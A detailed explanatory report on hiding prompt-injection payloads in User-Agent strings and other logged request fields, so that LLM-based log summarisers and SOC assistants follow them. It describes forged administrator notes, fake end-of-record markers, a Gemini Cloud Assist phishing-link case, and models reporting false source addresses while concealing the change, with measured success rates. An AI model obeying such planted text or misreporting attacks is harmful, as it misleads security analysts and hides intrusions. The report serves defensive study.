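# Hiding Malicious Instructions in Request Metadata Fields Such as User-Agent Strings

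## How a request header ends up in a language model's input

Hiding instructions in request metadata is an attack on software that uses a language model to read logs. Browsers, phone apps and scripts send a few descriptive fields, called request metadata, with each request to a web server. One of these fields, the User-Agent string, describes the client software, but the sender can write anything there. Servers routinely copy it into a log. For most of the web's history, the readers of that log were statistics programs and the occasional administrator.

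Companies now also pass their logs to language models, which summarise security alerts, look for the causes of outages and sometimes carry out repairs. A sentence in the User-Agent string can then act as an instruction to the model, even though the attacker who wrote it has no account on the system and never interacts with the model directly. This is a kind of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through material it is given to read rather than from its user. The text the attacker plants is called the payload.

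### What a request contains

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and web servers use to talk to each other. The standard that defines its requests is IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, also known as RFC 9110 (the IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes many of the internet's protocols). A request opens with a method, a target and a protocol version. Header fields follow, each with a name and a value, and after them comes the content, if there is any. A plain request for a text file has no content at all:

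```
GET /hello.txt HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
User-Agent: curl/7.64.1
```

Here the method is GET, which fetches data, and the client is curl, a command-line download tool. Servers use the User-Agent header to trace compatibility problems, work around the limitations of particular clients, and count visitors by browser and operating system. The Referer header (spelled this way in the HTTP standard) gives the address of the page where the client found the link. Site owners use it for analytics and to find broken links.

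Nothing in either header proves that its value is true, and the server has no signature to check or second copy to compare. The standard forbids senders from putting advertising in a product name and discourages them from using another product's name to look compatible, but a sender can ignore these rules. The IETF plainly expects some to do so, since in the same passage it tells servers what to assume when one client masquerades as another.

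The grammar of the field is also loose. A User-Agent value is a series of product names, each with an optional version number, and comments in parentheses can follow any of them. A comment may contain spaces and almost any printable character, so an English sentence in parentheses is valid. A run of bare words is also valid, because each word counts as a product without a version. HTTP sets no maximum length for a field, though servers impose their own. The firmest restriction is on line breaks and null characters, which are "invalid and dangerous" under the standard and which a recipient must reject or turn into spaces. A payload in a header therefore has to fit on one line, which is enough for a sentence.

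### From the request to the prompt

Suppose an attacker requests a page that does not exist on a company's website. The request's User-Agent string starts like an ordinary browser's and ends with a payload, shown below as a placeholder.

The server finds no such page, returns the error code 404 and writes a line to its access log. On the Apache HTTP Server, a common web server, this log covers every request the server processes, as Apache's *Log Files* explains. The guide also describes a popular layout, the Combined Log Format, which includes both the Referer and the User-Agent. In that layout the attacker's visit looks like this:

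```
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Oct/2026:09:21:07 +0000] "GET /old-login.php HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/141.0.0.0 Safari/537.36 [PLANTED TEXT]"
```

Some of this line is the server's own observation, and some is only what the client claimed:

| Part of the line | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.7 | The network connection (the client or its proxy) |
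| The two hyphens | Identity and login name, both missing here |
| Date and time | The server's clock |
| "GET /old-login.php HTTP/1.1" | The sender |
| 404 and 196 | The server: error code and size of the reply |
| "-" | The sender: the Referer, left out here |
| "Mozilla/5.0 … [PLANTED TEXT]" | The sender: the User-Agent |

The request line, the Referer and the User-Agent are attacker-controlled fields, meaning logged fields whose content an outsider can choose. Administrators can also configure Apache to log any other request header. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of language models in security work, lists equivalent fields from other services, including DNS queries (lookups of internet names) and the usernames typed into failed logins.

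The line then usually goes from the web server to a central store. For a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for intrusions, this store is a SIEM, a system that collects security logs from many machines and makes them searchable. Teams that keep services running use a similar store for telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces a system records about its own operation. A company may copy the same line into both stores, and the payload arrives intact if copying doesn't change the field.

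The header may stay in the logs for weeks before anything retrieves it. An analyst might prompt the retrieval by asking an assistant what happened on the website overnight, or an alert might start it automatically. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe monitoring tools that raise an alert when they see too many 404 errors in a short period. The alert activates an agent, a language model that can call tools such as searches or system commands. The agent queries the telemetry over several rounds to look for the cause.

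Whatever triggers the search, software pastes the results into a prompt. Pandey and Bhujang describe the common design as a simple one, in which the system fetches a batch of logs, puts them in front of the model and asks for a classification, a summary or a recommendation. A minimal version of the assembled prompt might read:

```
You help security analysts. Summarise the web server log
entries below and point out anything that needs attention.

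198.51.100.22 - - [14/Oct/2026:09:20:58 +0000] "GET /index.html HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (…)"
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Oct/2026:09:21:07 +0000] "GET /old-login.php HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (…) [PLANTED TEXT]"
```

The developer wrote the opening sentences of the prompt and an attacker wrote the end of the last line, but the model receives both as text in the same context window. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, they affect its summary. If it also has tools, it may issue a command or change a setting.

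### Why the planted text blends in

The User-Agent string in the example is normal, though it is more than a hundred characters long and names Mozilla, Gecko and Safari when the browser is Chrome. Browsers are also only a small part of the software that sends requests. The IETF's list includes billboard screens, bathroom scales, light bulbs and firmware updaters, and each can identify itself differently. User-Agent strings vary so much that nobody can reliably tell which ones are strange, and some extra words at the end of a long string do not stand out much.

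Instructions hidden in a log line would stand out to a person who read the whole line, but few people do. According to Apache's guide, an access log grows by a megabyte or more for every 10,000 requests, so a site with a million requests a day produces at least 100 megabytes of logs daily. People search such a file or count things in it, and handing it to a language model is appealing because the model will read the parts that nobody else reads.

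The attacker can also get text into a log just by sending a request, because the server records whatever arrives, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page must wait for a model to visit it. Pandey and Bhujang write that a probing request "is logged by design", and the same request can carry both the attack and an instruction to overlook it. Failed requests are logged too, and failure may even make the entry more likely to be read, since troubleshooting agents look for errors. One of Apache's sample configurations records the User-Agent only when the request ends in certain errors. Applications often write their own error messages as well. In an example from Pasquini and colleagues, a shop that receives a request for an unknown product logs the Referer value with the error.

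### Data and instructions in one stream

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example of indirect prompt injection. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the software and has only written text that it will process.

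Web developers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Parameterised queries fix this. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database parses the command without the text, so nothing in the text can change the command.

A language model receives the developer's request and the log line together in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly computes a likely next one. As David C puts it, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put labels around the log line to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens that the model has to interpret.

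Developers train models to rank a developer's instructions above commands in retrieved material, and this training has some effect. When the model that Pandey and Bhujang tested classified log entries, it ignored blunt commands to disregard its instructions but was often misled by a forged note from an administrator. Models therefore tend to favor the developer's instructions, but the right wording can overcome this tendency. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be, and that designers should plan for the failures that remain.

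### Earlier attacks on the readers of logs

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) traces the mistake of mixing data with commands to the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a whistle could operate it. The phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Logs have had the same problem, and each time the damage happened when a later program interpreted text that an earlier one had only stored.

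Log forging is the most basic version. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a program expects a number and logs any input that isn't a valid one. An attacker submits a word, an encoded line break, and then text in the log's own format. The log then appears to contain an extra entry recording that a user logged out, when nobody did. Forged entries like this can hide an intruder's activity or implicate someone else. Early versions of Apache had a related flaw. They copied control characters from clients straight into the log, and a terminal displaying the file would act on them. According to Acunetix's *Apache HTTP Server Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File Vulnerability*, attackers could use this to hide requests or make them appear to come from a different address.

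Script injection works similarly on log viewers that run in a browser. An attacker can put a script in a User-Agent string without ever seeing the viewer. If the viewer inserts the string into its page without cleaning it, the administrator's browser runs the script with the administrator's access.

The most serious precedent is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in thousands of Java programs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, traced the flaw to a feature that a member of the public contributed in July 2013. Log4j looked for special expressions in the messages it was logging and replaced them with values. Some expressions made it fetch the value from another machine, and an attacker who controlled that machine could send back code for the victim's server to run. An engineer at Alibaba reported the problem on 24 November 2021, and the fix came out on 10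 December, after reports of active attacks. The flaw received the maximum score of 10.0 on the standard severity scale. A single crafted request could give an attacker full control of a system, according to CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, a joint advisory from several governments.

The User-Agent string was an obvious place to put the expression. According to the security company Radware, form fields differ between applications, so attackers scanning the internet at random mostly used generic parameters and the headers that servers log most often, the User-Agent and the Referer. Someone writing instructions for a language model they know nothing about is in much the same position and would sensibly pick the same fields.

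These older attacks have remedies because each depends on special characters or syntax. Forging a log entry requires a line break. If the logging software escapes the break by writing it as a visible backslash and the letter n, the false entry stays inside the line it arrived in. Injecting a script requires angle brackets, which a log viewer can display as ordinary symbols. Since version 2.0.46, Apache has escaped control characters, quotation marks and backslashes in logged headers, although its general guide to logs still includes a warning that client text may appear unescaped. The maintainers of Log4j fixed Log4Shell by stopping the library from interpreting expressions in messages by default.

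Escaping does little to a sentence in English, because letters, spaces and full stops are not special characters, and a model can easily read a quotation mark with a backslash in front of it. Escaping can block a payload that imitates the tag marking the end of the log data and then poses as more official text, but a payload that only makes a plausible statement does not need tags. Pasquini and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, which leaves the log format intact and so gets past defences that enforce it. The Log4Shell fix does not carry over either, because Log4j could do its job without interpreting the messages it stored, whereas a company uses the language model to interpret them.

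### What the attacker can hope to gain

The easiest aim for an attacker is to cause a false report. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no way of altering the logs afterwards, who knows only that a language model will read them at some point. The model in their scenario has no tools, but the attacker can still benefit if it labels an intrusion harmless, leaves it out of a summary or advises the SOC to do nothing. The report can also include false details. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a 2025 demonstration by a security consultant, includes one summary that gives a false source address for a request and another that makes a payroll computer look compromised, which could send analysts to the wrong place while the real attack continues. The original log line still holds the true address in these cases, so the attack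 works only if the analyst trusts the summary without checking the log.

An attacker may instead want a person to act on the model's answer, which might contain a link to click, a command to paste or a repair to approve. The answer appears in the company's own tool, without the signs that make people wary of an email from a stranger. Many operations agents only recommend a repair and leave an engineer to carry it out, so Pasquini and colleagues design harmful repairs that resemble common, sensible ones, such as moving a database to a different version. Human approval is a weaker safeguard here than it sounds, because the engineer is judging a diagnosis that the attacker influenced.

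If an agent can act on its own, the attacker may need to fool only the model. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C estimates that the damage could be, at worst, whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That may not be much if the agent can only search one set of logs, but some of the operations agents that Pasquini and colleagues describe have command-line access to the systems they manage.

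## Gemini Cloud Assist: a log entry that produced a phishing link

In December 2024 Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, reported to Google that a User-Agent string could take over the answers of Gemini Cloud Assist. This AI assistant is part of the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage the servers, databases and programs they run on Google's machines. Its tasks include explaining log entries.

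A user selects an entry in Logs Explorer, the console's page for searching logs, and clicks "Explain this log entry". The logging service then sends the entry's text to Cloud Assist with a prompt to summarise it, according to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*. The prompt therefore has the same weakness as the minimal one in the previous section.

### The test

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) begins its account of the experiment by noting that the assistant was reading raw log entries. The researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a request for it arrives. They sent the function a request with a payload in the User-Agent header, which Google logged like any other. Then, acting as the victim, they opened the logs and used Gemini to explain them.

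Gemini's answer contained the attacker's message and a phishing link. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that the link led to a page posing as Google's. In a demonstration video, Tenable continued the scenario until the victim's login details were stolen. The researchers played both attacker and victim, so the test shows that Gemini would deliver the link but not how many real administrators would fall for it.

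The payload had two parts. Google's log store keeps the details of a request as named fields inside curly brackets, and a simplified version of the attacker's entry looks like this:

```
{
  "requestMethod": "GET",
  "status": 200,
  "userAgent": "[FAKE END OF RECORD] [PLANTED TEXT]"
}
```

The first part of the message was punctuation that made the log entry seem to end early. Tenable explains that this was meant to make Gemini read the text that followed as an instruction rather than as part of the entry. Properly escaping quotation marks prevents this problem in an ordinary program, but a language model has to infer where the entry ends. Tenable does not report trying the same message without the punctuation, so it is hard to know how much the punctuation contributed.

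### Why the victim would probably miss it

Cloud Assist displayed only a shortened version of the prompt it had received. According to Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-10, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the victim had to click "Additional prompt details" to see the full log entry containing the planted text. Google presumably shortened the prompt to keep the display tidy, but this hid the only visible sign of the attack.

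A suspicious user could also have read the original entry in Logs Explorer, but users have little reason to check it when the summary looks sensible.

The fake page looked like another Google page, so a link to it would hardly seem out of place in Google's own console. Administrators' accounts are also unusually valuable to steal because they can control a company's whole cloud environment.

### An ordinary question could trigger it

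If the attack had worked only through the "Explain this log entry" button, it would have succeeded only if the user happened to click it on the poisoned entry, out of possibly thousands.

The chat panel made this much easier. According to Tenable, any question that led Gemini to look for logs could trigger the attack, such as "What was the latest cloud function execution in my environment?" To answer, Gemini has to fetch a recent log entry. The attacker can make that entry theirs because sending the payload to a Cloud Function also runs it, so the attacker's request is the latest execution until somebody else runs the function.

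Tenable gives two more example prompts. In one, the user asks what is happening with some requests to a service that are giving them trouble. In the other, a developer says their app works for them but not for some of its users. Both prompts lead the assistant to look for failed requests, and an attacker can easily send some.

These are normal things to ask. Google Cloud's suggested prompts for the panel include one that asks for all configuration changes in the last 24 hours and one that reports unexplained issues with a project. Warning users about strange log entries would not help much here, because they never choose an entry and may not know that the assistant has read one.

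The attacker did not need an account with the victim. Tenable found that an attacker could send the header to any Google Cloud service reachable from the public internet, even one that gave the sender no permissions. These services include Cloud Functions, virtual machines, load balancers and file storage. An attacker could "spray" the same header across many customers' services and wait for somebody to ask Gemini a question. Tenable presents this as a possibility and does not describe trying it.

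### What else might an attacker have done?

Tenable demonstrated the deceptive link and warned that attackers might also misuse Gemini's connections to other Google services to take unauthorised actions or gain more access. Some coverage left out the demonstrated harm. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025), for example, describes the flaw as a way to compromise cloud resources and never mentions phishing.

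The most detailed version of the warning involves stealing data. The payload tells Gemini to list all of the victim's publicly exposed resources, or to look for mistakes in access permissions, and then to write a link whose address contains the results. If the user clicks the link, the browser sends the results to the attacker's server as part of the address. Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because Gemini has permission to query the Cloud Asset API, an interface for looking up a customer's resources.

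Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist* gives some support to this. Google explains there that the assistant has the same permissions as the user who is asking, and recommends a role that lets the assistant discover the user's resources. The assistant would then have an administrator's access when answering an administrator, which makes it worth attacking as a confused deputy.

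However, Cloud Assist's permission to run a query doesn't show that it would run one because of instructions in a log entry. Google Cloud states that the "Explain this log entry" button bases its summary only on the text of that entry, with no context from the customer's other resources. If the button already worked this way in 2024, the payload probably could not have collected anything through it. The chat panel is a more plausible route because it can look up other information. But Tenable published no example of Cloud Assist running such a query for an attacker, or of a link containing the results, so the data theft remains a reasonable guess.

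The evidence for unauthorised changes is even weaker. Tenable names three interfaces that attackers could have abused, for resource inventories, monitoring data and recommendations, but all three are mainly for looking up information. Tenable rated the flaw a medium risk, which seems about right for a demonstrated phishing attack with some worrying but untested ways to extend it.

Matan also examined Azure Copilot, Microsoft's equivalent assistant. In the summary of his July 2025 conference talk, *Read Between The Logs*, he writes that it did not yet seem "mature enough to be susceptible" to this kind of attack. Apparently it was safer because it could do less, a limitation Microsoft would probably want to remove.

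### From the report to the headlines

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google acknowledged the report the same day, confirmed the finding on 2 January 2025 and paid a bounty on 6 February. On 5 March, 76 days after the report, Google told Tenable that the issue was fixed. Tenable then asked for details of the fix, received them on 13 March and published its advisory on 19 March.

The finding reached a wider audience on 30 September, when Tenable presented it as one of three flaws under the name "Gemini Trifecta". Google had fixed the Cloud Assist flaw almost seven months earlier. Through the second flaw, a malicious website could plant instructions in a user's search history. Through the third, Gemini's browsing tool could send a user's saved information to an attacker's server. Google did not fix that flaw until June, according to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*.

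### What the fix removes and what it leaves

Google's fix was to stop rendering hyperlinks in all log summaries. Gemini writes links in Markdown, a notation that puts the visible words in square brackets and the address after them in round brackets. The console used to turn this into a clickable link, and after the fix it left the notation as it was:

```
Before:  see this link
After:   see this [link](ADDRESS)
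```

This change stops an attacker from hiding a phishing address behind a clickable link with harmless text. The user now sees the address and has to copy it into a browser by hand. The change also makes the data theft scenario harder, because it relied on a click, and an address full of the names of a company's own servers would look odd to anyone about to copy it.

The fix also works without having to recognise an attack. A filter that searches for malicious instructions may miss one with unusual wording, but the console can treat every link the same way, regardless of the payload's wording. Useful links in log summaries stop working too, but this is a small inconvenience.

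Tenable observed that Google had already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers to prevent data theft. Those restrictions appear not to have covered the log summaries in Cloud Assist.

But the fix only changes how the console displays an answer. Gemini still reads the planted text and may still follow it. An attacker can include an address that closely resembles a real one and hope the user copies it, have the assistant recommend a harmful command, or make the summary false. If a payload got the assistant to act through one of its integrations, changing how links are displayed would not undo that action. Google described the fix as covering "all log summarization responses", but it is unclear whether that includes every chat answer that draws on a log.

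The Hacker News reported that Google also "added more hardening measures to safeguard against prompt injections", but gave no details and did not connect them to Cloud Assist in particular. Tenable lists only the link change for this flaw, though it mentions a "layered" defence in Google's response to the search history flaw.

Google (2025) described a set of such layers in June of that year. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and extra text around the retrieved content reminds the model to stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links from answers, and some risky actions require the user's confirmation. The first two measures act on what the model reads, so they would address the cause of the Cloud Assist flaw more directly than the others. But the description covers the Gemini app and Google Workspace, the company's office software, so Cloud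 Assist may not have had the same protection.

In its guide to secure agents, Google calls it "a critical challenge" to reliably distinguish a user's commands from untrusted material, but the change to hyperlinks does not address that challenge.

### A more capable assistant

Cloud Assist can do much more now than when Matan tested it. Bachman and Envid (2026), in *Gemini Cloud Assist*, announced a version that compares logs with other measurements to find the cause of a fault and can automate work on a customer's infrastructure. Tenable's experiment cannot show whether a similar payload would work on this version, but an attacker who succeeded would have more to gain.

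A new feature lets the assistant investigate in the background when an alert goes off, without a user asking a question, and then report its findings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. Google announced the feature in private preview in April 2026, and an administrator has to enable it. Google says these investigations make no changes to the customer's environment. If that restriction holds, a planted instruction could at worst corrupt the findings.

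The assistant uses a separate tool to create, update and delete resources. Google Cloud's *Integrate Gemini Cloud Assist with third-party tools using MCP* specifies that this tool works only when the customer has enabled the Agent Actions setting. For a customer worried about poisoned logs, that setting matters far more than the appearance of links, because it determines whether the assistant can change anything.

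Google also offers a guardrail called Model Armor, a separate classifier that scans a model's input or output for attacks. It can screen traffic when outside applications connect to Cloud Assist through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside data and tools. Model Armor is optional, and Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Cloud Assist remote MCP server* warns that if customers also enable its logging, it records the entire text that it screens. Any planted instructions in that text would then be stored in another log.

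## Security assistants that misreport an attack

The payload in Gemini's log entry added a phishing link to an otherwise ordinary answer. An attacker targeting a SOC may gain more from an answer that omits or misstates a fact.

### Three summaries with a false address

In 2025 Tom Neaves, a consultant at LevelBlue's research team SpiderLabs, planted instructions in three kinds of log entry and gave each one to a different language model. He used the User-Agent header of a web request, the username in a failed login over SSH (a protocol for controlling a remote computer), and the account name and domain in a failed Windows login. An attacker can fill in any of these fields without a valid password. All three models followed the instructions, which were to give a false source address in the summary and not mention the change.

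The summaries also left out the planted text. One model quoted the User-Agent string but stopped before the payload. The model that read the Windows entry reported "no domain specified", although the domain field held half of the attacker's instructions. It then recommended that the analyst investigate the false address.

For the Windows test, Neaves had read that usernames were limited to 20 characters, which leaves little room for a payload, so he tested longer ones. Windows recorded 120 characters in each of the two fields. He told Microsoft, which decided that the long fields did not need an immediate fix. He withheld the example until January 2026, when LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* gave the details.

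These examples show that the attack can work, but not how often. Neaves printed one output for each payload and did not count failures. His prompts told the model that it was a SOC chatbot and should summarise the logs, but did not warn it that a log might contain instructions. He gave each model a single log entry, so other entries could not weaken the payload's effect. He also did not name the models or test a commercial SOC product.

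### A test with 48 conditions

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates in a study published in May 2026. They tested four kinds of payload on three tasks with four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. In each condition, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, processed 200 log entries: 120 that recorded an attack and 80 that were harmless.

A program generated the entries from templates for attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and suspicious scanning, with field names and scenarios modelled on two public datasets of network intrusions. The researchers then added a payload to one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry. They did not report results by field, so their study cannot show whether the User-Agent is a better hiding place than a username.

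The payloads differed in how they tried to influence the model:

| Kind of payload | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|
| Direct override | An order to disregard earlier instructions, with the desired verdict |
| Persona hijack | A claim to come from someone senior in the SOC who has approved the entry |
| Context manipulation | A fake marker for the end of the log, then a line laid out like a finished verdict |
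| Obfuscated payload | Ordinary text with a prefix that makes it look encoded |

The model had to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. It could not carry out the response itself, unlike the agents tested with planted commands in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026).

Pandey and Bhujang's main measure is the injection success rate, the share of the 120 malicious entries whose payload worked. If the model is choosing a label, the payload works if the model calls the entry benign. If the model is recommending a response, the payload works if the model advises doing nothing or discourages escalation. If the model is writing a summary, the payload works if the summary accepts the planted instruction, omits the attack, or concludes that the entry is harmless when its contents show otherwise.

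### The four defence modes

In the undefended mode, which the study calls naive, the prompt gives the model a role and lists the fields one after another. The structured mode puts each field in a labelled tag and warns the model that the values are untrusted data and not instructions. The same two fields might look like this in each mode:

```
Naive:
auth_user=guest user_agent=Mozilla/5.0 (…) [PLANTED TEXT]

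Structured:
<field name="auth_user">guest</field>
<field name="user_agent">Mozilla/5.0 (…) [PLANTED TEXT]</field>
```

The sanitised mode keeps the tags and the warning and adds a keyword filter, which replaces text that looks like an injection with the word "FILTERED". The filter has to recognise a payload to remove it. (A stricter form of sanitisation would replace every untrusted value before the model reads it, whatever the value contains.)

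The constrained mode also keeps the tags and the warning, but it restricts the model's output instead of filtering its input. Labels must come from a short list, such as benign, suspicious or malicious, recommendations must be one of three prewritten sentences, and summaries must follow templates. This mode does not include the keyword filter, so the study does not show how well the two would work together.

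### What worked

The table gives the injection success rates in percent. It leaves out the obfuscated payloads, which scored 0% everywhere.

| Task and payload | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label: claim of authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label: imitated log structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary: direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
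| Summary: claim of authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary: imitated log structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Response: direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Response: claim of authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response: imitated log structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Direct overrides never led the model to label an attack benign. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers have trained models to resist that well-known wording. A forged note from a SOC administrator worked much better, and without defences the model labelled 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%) benign.

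Neaves's plain instructions in LevelBlue's examples may have worked where direct overrides failed because he asked for a changed detail in a summary and did not tell the models to disregard earlier instructions. Direct overrides did have some success in Pandey and Bhujang's summaries, up to 15%. The unnamed models in LevelBlue's examples may also have been more likely to follow instructions.

The zeros for obfuscated payloads give no reason to think that properly encoded instructions would fail, especially against a model that is better at decoding them. The text was not encoded, and the study's example is a direct override with a misleading prefix. The zeros do suggest that the model could spot attacks, because it reported them properly when the planted text had no effect. None of the 48 conditions tests this directly by using malicious entries without a payload.

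Averaged over all payloads and tasks, the attack success rate was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% in the structured mode, 13.2% in the sanitised mode and 11.8% in the constrained mode. These averages make the model look somewhat safer than it is, because half of the payloads were of kinds that hardly worked, which an attacker has no reason to use. Payloads that claimed authority or imitated log structure succeeded about half the time with no defence and just under a quarter of the time in the constrained mode.

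The averages fell steadily, but there were some large differences between tasks. Tags and a warning cut the success of authority claims from 68% to 15% when the model chose a label, but only from 49% to 44% when it wrote a summary. The keyword filter was most useful against imitated log structure in summaries, perhaps because a fake end marker is easier to recognise than a plausible sentence.

With 120 malicious entries per condition, the main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could easily be due to chance. The true margin may be wider, because entries generated from the same templates resemble each other more than 120 separate attacks would. The researchers included harmless entries to guard against a defence that flags everything as malicious, but their published rates cover only the malicious entries, so it is unclear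 how many false alarms each defence causes.

### Why summaries are more exposed than labels

A model that writes a summary makes more decisions than one that only chooses a label. It also decides which details matter, what to leave out and how much doubt to express, and a payload can influence each of these decisions.

The clearest example is imitated log structure, which succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, although Pandey and Bhujang counted none with an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it mildly or said no action was needed. A program that checked the summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures.

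One of their examples started with an obvious SQL injection attempt in a web address, followed by a fake end-of-logs marker and a forged verdict. The model described the entry as "routine application traffic" and reported that it had been classified as benign. That looks like an explicit benign label, yet the count for this kind of payload was zero in every defence mode. The scoring program may have looked for something narrower.

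Part of the gap between summaries and labels comes from how the study defines success. A summary can fail by omission or tone, but a label fails only if it is the wrong word, so the 96% and 17% figures are not quite comparable. Still, the broader definition seems right for a SOC. If a summary describes a break-in as routine traffic, the analyst will probably move on to the next entry, whether or not it contains a particular word.

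The recommendations were harder to corrupt than the summaries, with attacks succeeding at most 39% of the time. But a single corrupted recommendation may do more harm, because the SOC receives advice to ignore a real attack.

### A fixed format does not protect the verdict

Restricting the output prevents some attacks. A model that can answer only with one of three words cannot write a phishing link like the one in Gemini's answer, or report a false address as in LevelBlue's examples. But the model still reads the payload before it chooses a word, so an attacker can still try to make it answer "benign," which the format allows.

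The results for authority claims suggest that a fixed format can even make attacks more successful. Their success rate on labels was 15% in the structured mode and 33% in the constrained mode, although both modes used the same tags and warning. This difference is too large to be explained by chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has few answers to choose from, a forged role makes it choose "benign" more often. They did not test this explanation, and they call the choice binary even though their method section lists three labels.

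*The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a post on Wolf Solutions' personal blog, reports the same problem in a small test of a homemade log analyser. The analyser had to answer in JSON, a structured text format, with a severity, a confidence score and a short summary. One payload was hidden in the name of a DNS query. A security model from Cisco correctly described the query as an instruction to suppress alerts, but classified it as harmless information with 90% confidence. The answer was valid JSON, so a program that acted only on the severity field would have discarded it, even though the summary described the attempt.

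The blog's test had only 18 events, eight of them carrying payloads, so its success rates mean little. But the example does show that a format check can easily confirm that a severity is on the approved list without establishing that it is the right one, which requires looking at the evidence again. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict, and that its output remain advisory when an alert is serious.

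### A simulated analyst that predicted the wrong attacks

Calls to a language model cost money, and its answers can change when the provider updates it. Pandey and Bhujang therefore also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that produces the same results every time without using a model. It turns each entry's identifier and the test conditions into a fixed pseudorandom number that determines whether the attack succeeds. They based the chances of success on earlier research on prompt injection.

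The simulation predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the actual rate was 0%. Its prediction was close for payloads that imitated log structure in undefended summaries (95% predicted, 96% actual), but it underestimated how well those payloads would work with the defences on.

Across all conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average error ranged from 22 to 30 percentage points, although the actual success rates averaged only about 17%.

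The simulation did badly mainly because its success rates came from older models. Direct overrides worked well in early research, and developers responded by training models against them. The simulation's fixed rates could not reflect that training. They also did not capture how much a payload's effect depends on the task, which became clear only when a real model did all three tasks.

Pandey and Bhujang's own success rates could be as misleading for a 2026 model as the earlier literature was for gpt-4o-mini, because they measured a small model that was already about two years old. Their 11.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk in a particular product. Their study does support the more general point that testing a SOC assistant only with direct overrides, or only on labels, would give false reassurance. It also shows that a simple warning in the prompt can help a lot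 on one task and barely at all on another.

### The other entries in the prompt

*The blind sentinel*, by a small research group called Emerging Evaluations Project, comes closer to this report's subject because the payload was always in the User-Agent field. The group built a log summariser that searches a store of entries and puts the most relevant ones in the model's prompt. The attack counted as successful if the summary included the attacker's email address, for example as the contact for reporting an incident.

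The group tested five small open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Over 2,250 runs, the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time. The rate was 60.4% when one of the store's 10 entries was poisoned. With 50 entries it fell to 0%, even though the search found the poisoned entry every time. The rate was also 0% with 100 entries, but the search never found the poisoned entry, so this result doesn't show whether the models would have resisted the attack.

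Repeating the payload in several entries did not help much. With 10 entries in total, the attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time, perhaps because the repetition made the text look like noise. Wrapping a single payload in security terms that matched the analyst's question succeeded 55.6% of the time with 10 entries and never with 50 or 100.

Other log entries can therefore weaken a payload's effect, but relying on this would be risky. Analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events, which are likely to include the attacker's requests, and small organisations may not have many logs. LevelBlue's models each read only one entry, which is close to the best case for the attacker.

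The exact rates may be unreliable. The search missed the disguised entry among 50 logs but found it every time among 100, which is odd if more logs make a payload harder to find. The difference probably comes from the particular logs used in each condition. If the group reused those logs from run to run, the 2,250 runs provide much less information than 2,250 independent runs would.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates from a much larger benchmark. The benchmark tested three production models with 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained attacks on the model. The attackers' aims included hiding activity, raising false alarms and extracting information. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%.

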